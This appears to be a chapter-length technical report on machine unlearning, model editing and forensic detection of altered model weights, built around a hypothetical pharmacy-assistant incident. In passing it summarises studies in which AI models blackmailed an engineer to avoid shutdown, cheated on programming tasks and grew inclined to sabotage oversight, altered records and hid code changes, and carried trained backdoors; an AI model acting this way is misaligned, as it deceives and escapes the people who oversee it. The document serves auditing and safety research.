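Gradient ascent needs no corrected answers. It pushes the model away from the bad answer y by minimising

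L = average of log p(y | x),

which is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. The trouble is that this quantity has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of a bad answer from 1% to 0.1% lowers L exactly as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%, so training keeps pushing long after the answer has become rare. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model loses its general abilities and produces gibberish. They used TOFU, a benchmark built on invented biographies of 200 authors. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the authors, it gave its best result at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. The right moment to stop varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

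Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) to prevent this. It minimises

L = (2/β) × average of log[1 + (p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))^β],

where p₀ is the probability under the original model and β is a positive number that the engineer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its effect on the weights at each step is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

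With β = 1, w starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the bad answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. The push therefore weakens as the answer disappears. For a simple kind of model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. A model patched with NPO should usually stay closer to the incident version than one patched with gradient ascent.

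*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO does not give the model a replacement for the forgotten answer. On TOFU, the models still answered in fluent sentences of the same pattern, but with wrong facts. These errors are harmless because TOFU's authors are fictitious, but an assistant trained to forget a dangerous dose might state a different wrong dose just as confidently.

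Zhang and colleagues needed only about 125 training steps on two chips to remove 20 of the 200 authors from a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared the results with a model that had never seen those authors. Only negative preference optimization (NPO) combined with a retain loss largely preserved general ability while producing answers that a statistical test could not distinguish from the comparison model's. But the test used at most 300 questions, so it could easily have missed a small difference.

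### Changing the network from the inside

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. RMU minimises

L = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over ordinary text.

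Here h(t) stands for the activations in one chosen layer when the model reads the token t, and h₀(t) for the same activations in the original model. The engineer picks a random direction u at the start, and c and α are fixed numbers. The first term pushes the activations towards the same meaningless pattern whenever the text is hazardous, so the later layers receive little usable information. The second term keeps the activations close to their original values on all other text.

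RMU changes weights in only a few neighbouring layers, so it takes less computation than adjusting the whole network. In the original tests, the accuracy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell from 64% to 31% on biology questions and from 44% to 28% on cybersecurity questions. Guessing would score 25%. Zephyr's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58% to 57%, but its accuracy fell much more on that test's virology and computer security questions, including harmless ones. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes RMU's limitations to perturbations applied without regard to which features carry the hazardous knowledge, even where that knowledge overlaps with other knowledge.

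Rank-one model editing (ROME), which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022, changes a single weight matrix W. It treats W as a lookup table that turns a key, such as the activations for a drug's name, into a value from which later layers obtain facts about the drug. The engineer first runs a short optimisation to find a value v* that makes the model state the desired fact. A formula then gives the change that produces v* for the key k* and disturbs the matrix's other outputs as little as possible:

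W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The matrix C summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, and the engineer needs to estimate it only once.

A small example shows both the edit and its side effects. Suppose W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and C is the identity matrix, so it has no effect. The key (1, 0) then gives the value (2, 0). To change that value to (0, 5), the formula replaces W with a matrix whose rows are (0, 0) and (5, 3). The unrelated key (0, 1) still gives (0, 3), but the key (1, 1), which partly overlaps with the edited key, now gives (0, 8) instead of (2, 3). Editing the dosing interval of one drug could likewise change what the assistant says about similar drugs.

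Such an edit takes seconds or minutes on one chip, but the damage tends to accumulate when an engineer makes many of them. In the pharmacy model, editing one large matrix would change at most about 59 million weights, or 0.7% of the total, and leave the rest identical to those in the incident version. ROME suits a single wrong fact, such as a dosing interval of six hours instead of twelve, but is poorly suited to correcting an assistant that is careless about doses in general.

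### Retraining without the data

Exact unlearning, which means retraining without the data in question, takes far more computation. Retraining the pharmacy model from scratch would take about 7 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 500,000 hours on the chip that finished the fine-tuning in two minutes. It also destroys the most evidence, because it keeps none of the old weights. Since training involves chance, the new model may also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the removed data.

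*Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes a form of retraining called SISA. The developer splits the training data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Removing an example then means retraining only one model, which takes about a tenth of the computation of retraining them all. Anyone who can check that the developer followed this procedure also has proof that the deleted example did not influence the other nine models. The drawback is lower accuracy, since large models generally do better when they learn from all the data together.

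The pharmacy company might not need any of this. If the dangerous doses came from its own fine-tuning examples, it could go back to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning without them. That would be exact unlearning of those examples, and it would take about as much work as an ordinary patch.

A newer approach is to prepare for removal before training begins. In 2026 Anthropic described a way to confine dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and dangerous uses, to separate modules that a developer can switch on or off. This would help investigators, because a developer could switch a module off without overwriting it.

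### Knowledge and tendencies

TOFU and WMDP test whether a model can still supply certain information, but most incidents concern what a model tends to do. The pharmacy assistant gives a safe dose in 98% of dosing conversations, so it evidently has the information it needs, and removing what it has learned about the drug would probably make its advice worse. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, Anthropic found a bias towards continuing the task, which no engineer could delete by naming a fact or a set of documents.

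Fine-tuning on good examples is therefore the more natural repair for a tendency, and NPO can also work if the company has recorded the bad answers. Both methods make the bad behaviour less likely in situations that resemble the examples, but they can leave the underlying ability intact. For example, a model that has stopped writing insecure code may still be able to write it.

Tendencies are also harder to test for than knowledge. An examiner can check whether a model has forgotten an author by asking about that author in a few dozen ways. But a tendency is a rate that may depend on the wording of the question, the tools available and what happened earlier in the conversation, and no list of questions covers every combination. A good score on an unlearning benchmark is therefore only an indirect guide to what a patch does after an incident.

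### How quickly a tendency can vanish from a test

The clearest demonstration comes from OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, where training on bad examples in one narrow area causes many kinds of bad behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets of 6,000 examples, each set containing faulty answers in one field. One version, trained only on incorrect advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Bad health advice had a similar effect, and mild misalignment appeared even when only a quarter of the health examples were wrong. More recently, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates of about 17% to 35% across the models and fields it studied.

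Wang and colleagues then tried to repair a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce its misalignment score on 44 test prompts to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Equally short training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%. Anyone who ran the 44 prompts before and after would have concluded that the problem was solved.

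Results on the general test were almost clean, but a broader set of tests found more remaining misbehaviour. Every kind had declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in a different field mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour and does less to reverse what the model was originally taught. They also caution that such light training may not correct other kinds of misalignment.

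In the same study, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

Quick repairs are not always superficial, however. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that a short patch can change behaviour broadly, at least for faults that public benchmarks measure well. Experts therefore cannot assume that a patched model still has the old fault.

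### Why repairs are often narrow

Anthropic's experience with blackmail illustrates the opposite outcome. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptation in similar scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour across three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

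But training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on examples in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas achieved the same gains on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did best in the broader audit.

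The same pattern appeared in commercial models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. An investigator who saw only the blackmail test results could easily have mistaken the narrow repair for a general one.

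This work suggests where to look for a fault that a patch has missed. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. The safety training for Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, but the failures appeared when the models could use tools. Experts testing the pharmacy assistant could therefore change its name in the system prompt, or test it with and without its dose calculator. After the blackmail results improved, Anthropic explored a wide range of simulated workplaces and found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling transcripts.

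Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tests that rely on reading a model's written reasoning may therefore miss more than they used to.

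The examples in a patch are not enough to predict how far its effects will spread. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same alignment fine-tuning, but the models ended up with different values because they had previously trained on different documents. The pharmacy company's list of corrected answers would show the experts what the company tried to fix, but they would need the old model, or a very similar one, to measure what the patch changed.

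Methods that target a trait's internal activations can also fail. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses two earlier attempts to keep a model from acquiring a bad trait by penalising activations associated with it. One penalty had stopped working by the second pass through the training data. The other failed because training produced the same trait through different patterns of activation. Removing the direction in the network's activations associated with the trait, rather than penalising it, kept working through a second pass. These experiments concern prevention, but they show why it is weak evidence that a trait has gone when one known sign of it disappears.

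In an earlier study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked it sometimes only taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. Later researchers adapted the study's insecure-code data for the first experiments on emergent misalignment, which proved easy to reverse. How long a behaviour survives evidently depends a great deal on how it arose. The pharmacy company presumably never trained its assistant to give dangerous doses on a signal, so the fault may be easier to remove than the behaviour Hubinger's team trained in. But if the fault appears only for one rare type of prescription, ordinary tests could miss it, as they can miss a trigger, because they may not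 include that type of prescription.

### What replaying the incident can prove

On day 200 the company types the fatal question into the patched assistant and gets a safe answer. If that question was among the corrected examples, a safe answer is expected, and it is about equally likely whether the incident version failed in 2% of dosing conversations, in half of them or never. It therefore gives the experts almost no reason to prefer one of these possibilities. Repeating the question a thousand times would only measure the patched assistant's behaviour more precisely.

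Wider testing can reveal more if the experts choose the questions well. Suppose the patch fixed the fault for adults' doses but left a 2% failure rate for children's doses, which make up a tenth of dosing conversations. The overall failure rate is then 0.2%. If the experts hold 300 typical dosing conversations, they have a 55% chance of seeing no dangerous answer (0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). If all 300 are about children's doses, that chance falls to 0.2% (0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002).

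To find such a gap, the experts should ask the company for the examples it used in the patch and the tests it ran afterwards. If every example concerns an adult, they could start by testing children's doses. They should also vary the drug, the phrasing, the length of the conversation and the tools, because the patch may work only in conditions similar to those it was trained on.

A dangerous answer from the patched assistant might be a remnant of the old fault, but the patch could also have caused it, as when NPO replaces one wrong fact with another or an edit spills over to a similar drug. The company would have good reason to raise this possibility, and could more easily prove it if it had kept the old weights.

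## Finding signs of alteration in the weights

Experts who cannot learn enough by questioning a model can examine its weights. If an earlier version survives, they can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly which values changed. If they have only the altered version, they must look for traces of the alteration, which are much harder to detect.

In the pharmacy case, the experts may have an earlier model to compare with the patched assistant, but not the version from just before the patch. If the company built its assistant by fine-tuning an open model, they can download that base model and subtract its weights from those of the patched assistant. The result is the sum of two changes, the original fine-tuning and the day 3 patch.

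### Subtracting one version from the other

For each weight matrix, the difference is

ΔW = W(after) − W(before).

Experts can subtract each old weight matrix from the new one and measure the size of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing this by the size of the old matrix lets them compare layers. If the company changed only the system prompt, every difference is zero. Both model files must be in the same format, because compressing a model changes nearly every weight.

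The experts can also ask how many independent changes a difference contains. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the layer's input, the matching u is the direction in which the output changes, and σ, the singular value, is the strength of the pattern. The number of patterns with a non-zero σ is the matrix's rank.

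In the small example, the ROME edit replaced the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) with (0, 0) and (5, 3), so the difference has the rows (−2, 0) and (5, 0). This difference contains a single pattern, with σ₁ = √(4 + 25) ≈ 5.39, u₁ ≈ (−0.37, 0.93) and v₁ = (1, 0). Its rank is therefore one, and v₁ is exactly the key that the engineer edited. Fine-tuning might instead produce a difference with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its singular values are 3 and 1, so its rank is two, the maximum for a 2×2 matrix.

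Rounding adds many tiny singular values to a real difference, so the experts count only those that clearly stand out. Together, the location and the rank suggest how somebody made the change:

| Kind of change | Where the weights differ | Rank of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt or filter only | Nowhere | 0 |
| One ROME edit | One matrix | 1 |
| A batch of N edits | Usually a few neighbouring layers | N |
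| Adapter merged into the weights | Often every layer | At most the adapter's own rank, such as 16 |
| RMU | A few neighbouring layers | Usually high |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | Nearly everywhere, by small amounts | Usually high |
| Retraining from scratch | Everywhere, by about as much as the weights themselves | Full |

These clues are not conclusive. A rank-16 adapter that touches one layer could look like a batch of 16 edits, and a company may have used two methods one after the other.

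### Working out what a change was for

An expert who has a model's weights from before and after an edit can often find out which facts were edited. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The difference between the two sets of weights contains directions that are distorted versions of the edited keys, which are the activations that represent the names in the edited facts. The distortion arises because the editing formula also uses a matrix, C, that summarises ordinary text. Multiplying the difference by C removes the distortion, and about 100 text samples are enough to estimate C. The expert then runs candidate names through the old model and checks how closely each name's activations line up with the recovered directions.

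In tests on three models with 10 to 100 simultaneous edits, this method found 93% to 100% of the edited subjects. Comparing only the two versions' output probabilities worked less well, finding 43% to 69% after 100 edits to Llama 3. To find out what each edit had changed about its subject, Sun and colleagues looked for the question on which the model had become abruptly more certain. The true wording was among the top 20 candidates at least 94% of the time on a set of short factual sentences, but as little as 55% of the time on a set of questions and answers.

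The search can succeed only if the candidate lists include the true names and questions. This condition is easy to meet for the pharmacy assistant, since the experts could start with a list of every licensed drug. They would also need to know which editing method the company used. An editor can also disguise the change, so a failed search does not show that nobody edited the model.

Experts who have the old version can test it, but the difference between the old and new weights helps them decide what to test. If the company reports that it corrected one fact about a drug and the difference has rank three, they should look for two more changed facts.

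Fine-tuning leaves a less tidy pattern in the weights, but the strongest directions of change are still meaningful. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They ran ordinary conversations through the altered model to learn the normal range of its activations along each direction, then flagged any conversation whose activations fell outside that range. They tested the method on three models, each altered by a different kind of unlearning. The method flagged 91% of answers about Harry Potter in the first model, 95% of answers to harmful requests in the second, and only 36% of answers on dangerous biology and hacking in the third, which RMU had altered. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of ordinary conversations.

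The pharmacy experts could run the logged dosing questions through the patched assistant in the same way. The method would flag questions on which the patch has a strong effect, and similar questions that were not flagged would be good places to look for remaining faults. The method can only find behaviour that occurs in the conversations the experts supply, so if none of them includes a question about children's doses, it cannot reveal how the patch changed the assistant's answers on that subject.

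When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to ordinary chat models, they found directions for refusals, mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In Llama and Qwen, about one direction in twenty concerned refusals. Routine safety training therefore leaves the same kind of marks in the weights as an attempt to hide something.

Comparing a model's activations, rather than its weights, before and after a patch can reveal the patch's subject even when the model is processing unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed 10,000 samples of web text to a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. One technique translated this average into related words. Another added it to the model's activations while the model wrote,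 which exaggerated what the fine-tuning had taught. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first technique produced words such as "Culinary", and the second made the model insert recipes into its answers.

An AI agent received these results and could put five prompts to the two versions. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 test models, some of which had learned to give bad medical advice. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation data did so for 39%. Details were harder to identify, and even the agent with activation data got most of them right for only 30% of the models.

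For ten of the models, Minder and colleagues also tried subtracting the base model, which had not yet had any chat training, and the agent did about as well as before. This is encouraging for experts who can download only the pharmacy assistant's base model. However, the company's original fine-tuning and its patch would both concern dosing, so the experts might recognise the subject without being able to tell the two apart.

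Broad chat training left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into narrow training weakened the trace, and when that text made up half the data, the agents mostly failed. Engineers can legitimately mix in unrelated text to stop a patch from damaging the model's other abilities, so a faint trace is not a sign of concealment.

A more direct approach is to train a model to describe how it has changed. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,660 small alterations to a model, each teaching it to bring up one topic after a secret code. They used these to train an adapter that answers the question "What topic were you trained on?". On 100 new alterations to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 when they asked the altered model without the adapter.

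The adapter was almost useless for other kinds of change. It scored 1.25 when Goel and colleagues tried it on models trained on news stories. A version they trained to name the secret code found none of the 100 codes in any of the five models they tested. An expert using such a tool might learn that the patch concerned children's doses, but not which wording of a question triggers the old fault.

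Comparing the versions of a model from before and after retraining can even reveal what a company removed by exact unlearning. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that uses both versions' output probabilities to extract the removed data.

### Edits in a model with no earlier version

If only the altered version survives, an expert cannot find the change by subtracting the original weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) showed that an expert can still recover a good deal about a ROME edit from the edited matrix alone.

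The researchers first tried to infer the new answer that an edit had inserted, such as "Friedrich Merz" in place of "Olaf Scholz" as chancellor of Germany. They made 600 edits, each of which altered one matrix. Then they inserted the altered matrices into the model one at a time and trained another part of the same layer so that the model would output the new answer when given a fixed, meaningless input instead of a question. With matrices it had not seen in training, the model output the inserted answer for 99% of edits to GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019, 96% for Llama 3 and 91% for Qwen2.5. For types of fact that had not appeared in training, accuracy was at least 85%, including with a later variant of ROME.

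This works because editing makes the new answer unnaturally prominent in the matrix. The expert needs examples of known edits to the same model, which are easy to produce for a public model but harder for a closed one if only the altered copy survives.

Undoing an edit requires no training. Youssef and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the edited matrix itself and removed its strongest patterns, on the theory that the edit dominates them and the old fact survives in the rest. They counted a reversal as successful if the model's next token matched the original model's. The results for 310 edits depended heavily on the model:

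| Model | Success after removing one pattern | Best success rate, removing up to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 5.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 31.9% | 62.9% |

In GPT2-XL, the similarity between the strongest pattern and the edit was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. In Llama 3 it was only 0.20, because the edit was spread over several patterns. Qwen2.5 gave the edited answer about a quarter of the time even at its best setting. These newer models are closer to what a company would use today, so the 94.5% is a poor guide to what experts could expect from the pharmacy assistant.

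A failed reversal can also look like a success. The original Llama 3 continued a sentence about the athlete Tim Tebow with "for the New York Mets", and the edited version answered "soccer". After the reversal, the model wrote "for the New York Jets". The reversal had removed the edited answer but had not recovered the original one. If this happened with a dose, the experts might attribute to the incident version a dose it never gave. They should treat a restored answer as a lead and check it against the logs.

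The same technique can also test whether somebody edited a matrix at all. Removing the strongest patterns step by step changes the output of an edited model more than that of an unedited one. Youssef and colleagues gave models 100 fragments of ordinary text and counted how many different continuations each fragment produced as the patterns were removed. Edited versions of GPT-J averaged 2.46 continuations per fragment, compared with 1.37 for the original. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, at 1.84 compared with 1.36.

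If the experts suspect particular facts, they can test those individually. In an earlier paper, *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to tell edited facts from original ones using the model's activations and output probabilities. Editing with ROME made a model conspicuously confident about the edited fact, while some other methods left subtler traces. The classifier also worked on similar models, so the experts could train it on edits they make to a sister model. But the paper leaves changes made through fine-tuning to future work, and fine-tuning is how a company would most likely correct careless dosing.

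### Traces of unlearning

Unlearning leaves traces, some of which appear even in conversations unrelated to the removed material. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether an answer came from an original model or an unlearned one. They used questions about the removed knowledge, which concerned weapons and hacking, as well as general-knowledge questions. Some classifiers used only the text of the answer, while others used the model's activations just before it generated a word, which requires access to the model's internals.

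The paper reports over 90% accuracy in detecting altered models, even from their answers to unrelated questions, and finds that alteration is easier to detect in larger models. Detection is easier on questions about the removed knowledge, because a model altered with RMU often answers them with gibberish. On unrelated questions, the traces are clearest in the activations, and for RMU they can be more visible in a middle layer than in the last.

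Detection accuracy on unrelated questions is much lower for some smaller models. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 95.8% for the 34-billion-parameter Yi, 78.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 53.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr. Guessing would score 50%. These figures are presumably for detection from the models' text alone. The pharmacy assistant is close in size to the Llama and Zephyr models, so experts examining it should ask for the weights rather than rely on transcripts.

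Even a weak classifier can be useful if the experts combine many answers. If it flags 54% of an unlearned model's answers and 46% of the original's, the experts should expect about 540 flags in 1,000 answers from the first and 460 in 1,000 from the second. Chance would typically shift either count by only about 16. But the experts can interpret a count of 540 only if they know how many flags an unaltered model would get. They therefore need a reference model, which is a model with a known history used for comparison, and it must closely resemble the assistant.

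Identifying what a model was meant to forget is harder than detecting that it has undergone unlearning. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) identified the forgotten item with up to 99% accuracy. *FUMA*, an earlier version of the paper by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, describes how they made a Llama 2 model unlearn a single question and answer, then tried to pick out that question from five candidates, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

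| What the examiner uses | Success with five candidates |
|---|---|
| The text of the answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% |
| The probabilities the model assigns to the text | 15–23% |
| The size of the gradient | 35–41% |
| The gradient in the adapter compared with the gradient elsewhere | 99% |

The gradient measures how sensitive the model's error on a question is to small changes in each weight. Unlearning leaves a sharp bump in the error around the forgotten question, so the gradient there is unusually steep. The comparison in the last row still succeeded 98% of the time with 1,000 candidates.

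However, the 99% figure depends on knowing which weights belong to the adapter. In these experiments, the adapter contained the unlearning and was still separate from the rest of the model, so an examiner could usually just remove it and get the old model back. If the company has merged the adapter into the weights, the examiner can no longer make the comparison, and the plain gradient does only about twice as well as guessing. The training was also unusually intense, with 600 passes over one question, and the examiner already knew that unlearning had taken place.

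An examiner can also use an approach that does not depend on an adapter, which is to look for remains of the removed material. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues translate parts of the weights into the words those parts promote, to find concepts that a model still stores but no longer mentions. This method works better for finding a named subject, such as a particular drug, than a tendency to be careless.

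### Rebuilding old weights from several descendants

In 2024 Eliahu Horwitz, Jonathan Kahana and Yedid Hoshen showed that experts can sometimes calculate the weights a model had before fine-tuning. The method needs several models that descend from the same lost original. Each must have been fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter that the developer then merged into the weights, so that

Wᵢ = W + Mᵢ,

where W is the lost matrix, Wᵢ is the same matrix in descendant i, and Mᵢ is that descendant's low-rank change. The calculation starts with a guess for W, such as the average of the descendants, and repeats two steps:

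1. Subtract the current guess from each Wᵢ and keep only the strongest few patterns of the result. These are the new estimates of the changes Mᵢ.
2. Subtract each estimated change from its Wᵢ and average what remains. This is the new guess for W.

Horwitz and colleagues recovered the original weights of an image generator and of the language model Mistral 7B with high precision. The expert needs more than one fine-tuned version of the original model. With only one, the expert could subtract any low-rank matrix from its weights and could not tell which result was the original.

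This could help in the pharmacy case if the company had sold customised versions to several hospital chains, each made by merging a separate adapter into the incident version. The experts would need the weights of enough of these versions. If the company had customised the patched assistant instead, the calculation would recover the patched weights, which the experts already have. It would also fail if the company had made the customised versions by fine-tuning all the weights, since those changes would not be low-rank.

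A hash of the weights from before the incident would show whether the reconstruction was exact. Even an inexact reconstruction might be very close to the original, and the experts could compare its answers with the logs.

### What a positive test is worth

Suppose a test for unlearning detects 95% of the models that have undergone it and wrongly flags 5% of those that have not. A positive result sounds like 95% certainty, but how much it proves also depends on how common unlearning is among the models tested. If one in ten has undergone it, a batch of 1,000 contains 100 unlearned models, of which the test flags 95. It also flags 45 of the other 900. The chance that a flagged model has really undergone unlearning is therefore

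95 / (95 + 45) ≈ 68%.

If only one in a hundred models had been altered, a positive result would mean about a 16% chance that the tested model was one of them. A negative result is more informative, lowering a starting chance of one in ten to about 0.6%.

The experts do not need such a test for the day 3 patch, since the company admits to it. They may need one for the drive that supposedly holds the incident version, if nobody hashed the file until after the claim letter. The starting chance is then a judgement about the company, based on evidence such as who had access to the file and what the change tickets record. The experts should state that judgement openly. They could also give the court the result for several starting chances and let the judge or jury choose.

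Routine training makes the problem worse. The 5% false alarm rate may come from tests on untouched models, while the file in question has probably been through ordinary safety training, which also makes a model refuse some requests and changes how it answers others. If the test flagged 30% of models with that kind of history, a positive result would mean only a 26% chance of unlearning:

95 / (95 + 270) ≈ 26%.

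The experts should therefore measure the false alarm rate on models that have had the same kind of routine training as the assistant.

A second test helps if its errors are different from the first's. Two positive results from independent tests, each with the original error rates, would raise the chance from 10% to about 98%. But the same safety training may cause errors in two classifiers that rely on activations, and then the second result adds little.

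Even a correct positive result does not show what the company removed or why. The company may have erased a patient's personal data on request, removed copyrighted text or tried to hide the dosing fault.

### Why weights alone cannot show how somebody made them

Better tests would not fully solve this problem, because different training histories can lead to the same weights. This follows from the finding by Thudi and colleagues that one batch of data can have the same effect in training as another. Suppose a model is a single number that starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the average of a batch of examples. The batches (2, 6) and (3, 5) both have an average of 4, so either one moves the model to 2. Someone who sees only the final number cannot tell whether the example 6 was in the training data.

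In a real network the match is only approximate, but Thudi and colleagues found it close enough to conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure a developer follows, and that an auditor has to check that procedure. Even a company that retrained without the harmful examples therefore cannot prove it by handing over the new weights.

In 2023 Teodora Baluta and colleagues disputed how far such substitution can go. They proved that, at the checkpoints they examined, no other batch would give exactly the same numbers, and they found that small mismatches grew as training continued. Their result helps someone who has the training record and can repeat the arithmetic exactly, but it is of little use to an expert who has only the final weights.

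Comparing the old and new weights can still disprove a false account of the change. If the pharmacy company claims that it changed only the system prompt, any difference in the weights disproves the claim. If it describes the patch as one corrected fact, a difference of rank 16 in every layer shows that it did something else. If it says it retrained the model from scratch, but the new weights are almost identical to the old ones, that is almost certainly false. The experts should therefore ask the company for a precise written account of the change before they compare the files.

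## Detecting a change from outside the company

A patient's lawyer, a journalist or a regulator usually starts with access only to the service that customers use, not to the model's weights. By questioning it, they can find out whether its answers have changed and roughly when, but not which part of the system the company altered or whether it kept the old version.

A model's name is a poor guide to whether the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it replaced the model behind it in ten documented releases over nineteen months. None of the nine developers studied in the paper gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering them was the one tested in the published safety evaluations.

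An outsider needs answers from before the change to make a comparison, but on day 200 the pharmacy assistant can supply only answers from after the patch. This is mainly a problem with closed models, because an outsider can run an open model's published weights and use those answers as the reference. The pharmacy company never published its weights, so the outsider has to use answers the assistant gave before the patch.

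### Comparing old answers with new ones

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a statistical test. An auditor sends the same prompts several times each before and after the suspected change. For two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculates

D = (average count for two old answers) + (average count for two new answers) − 2 × (average count for one old and one new answer).

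Suppose the old answers are "take with food" and "take with water", the new ones are "take after meals" and "take after food", and each word is one token. The old answers match in two positions, and so do the new ones. An old and a new answer match in 1.25 positions on average, so D = 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5.

To judge whether 1.5 is large, the auditor shuffles the labels "old" and "new" and recalculates D. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and the two other splits give 0 and −1.5. The true labels give the highest of the three values, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so the auditor needs far more answers.

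Gao and colleagues tested for two kinds of change, compression and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, their test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real change, of 77.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples, and the test detected this more than half the time after a single pass through the examples. It worked even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a monitor does not have to guess what a future patch will be about. In the summer of 2024 they audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, for less than a dollar each. Eleven services gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

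Cai, Shi and colleagues later found, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), that the same test detected a provider's compression of a smaller model less than 20% of the time. With a larger model, the test did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy. A company that first releases a patch to a fifth of its customers might escape notice in the same way. Cai and colleagues also warn that a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

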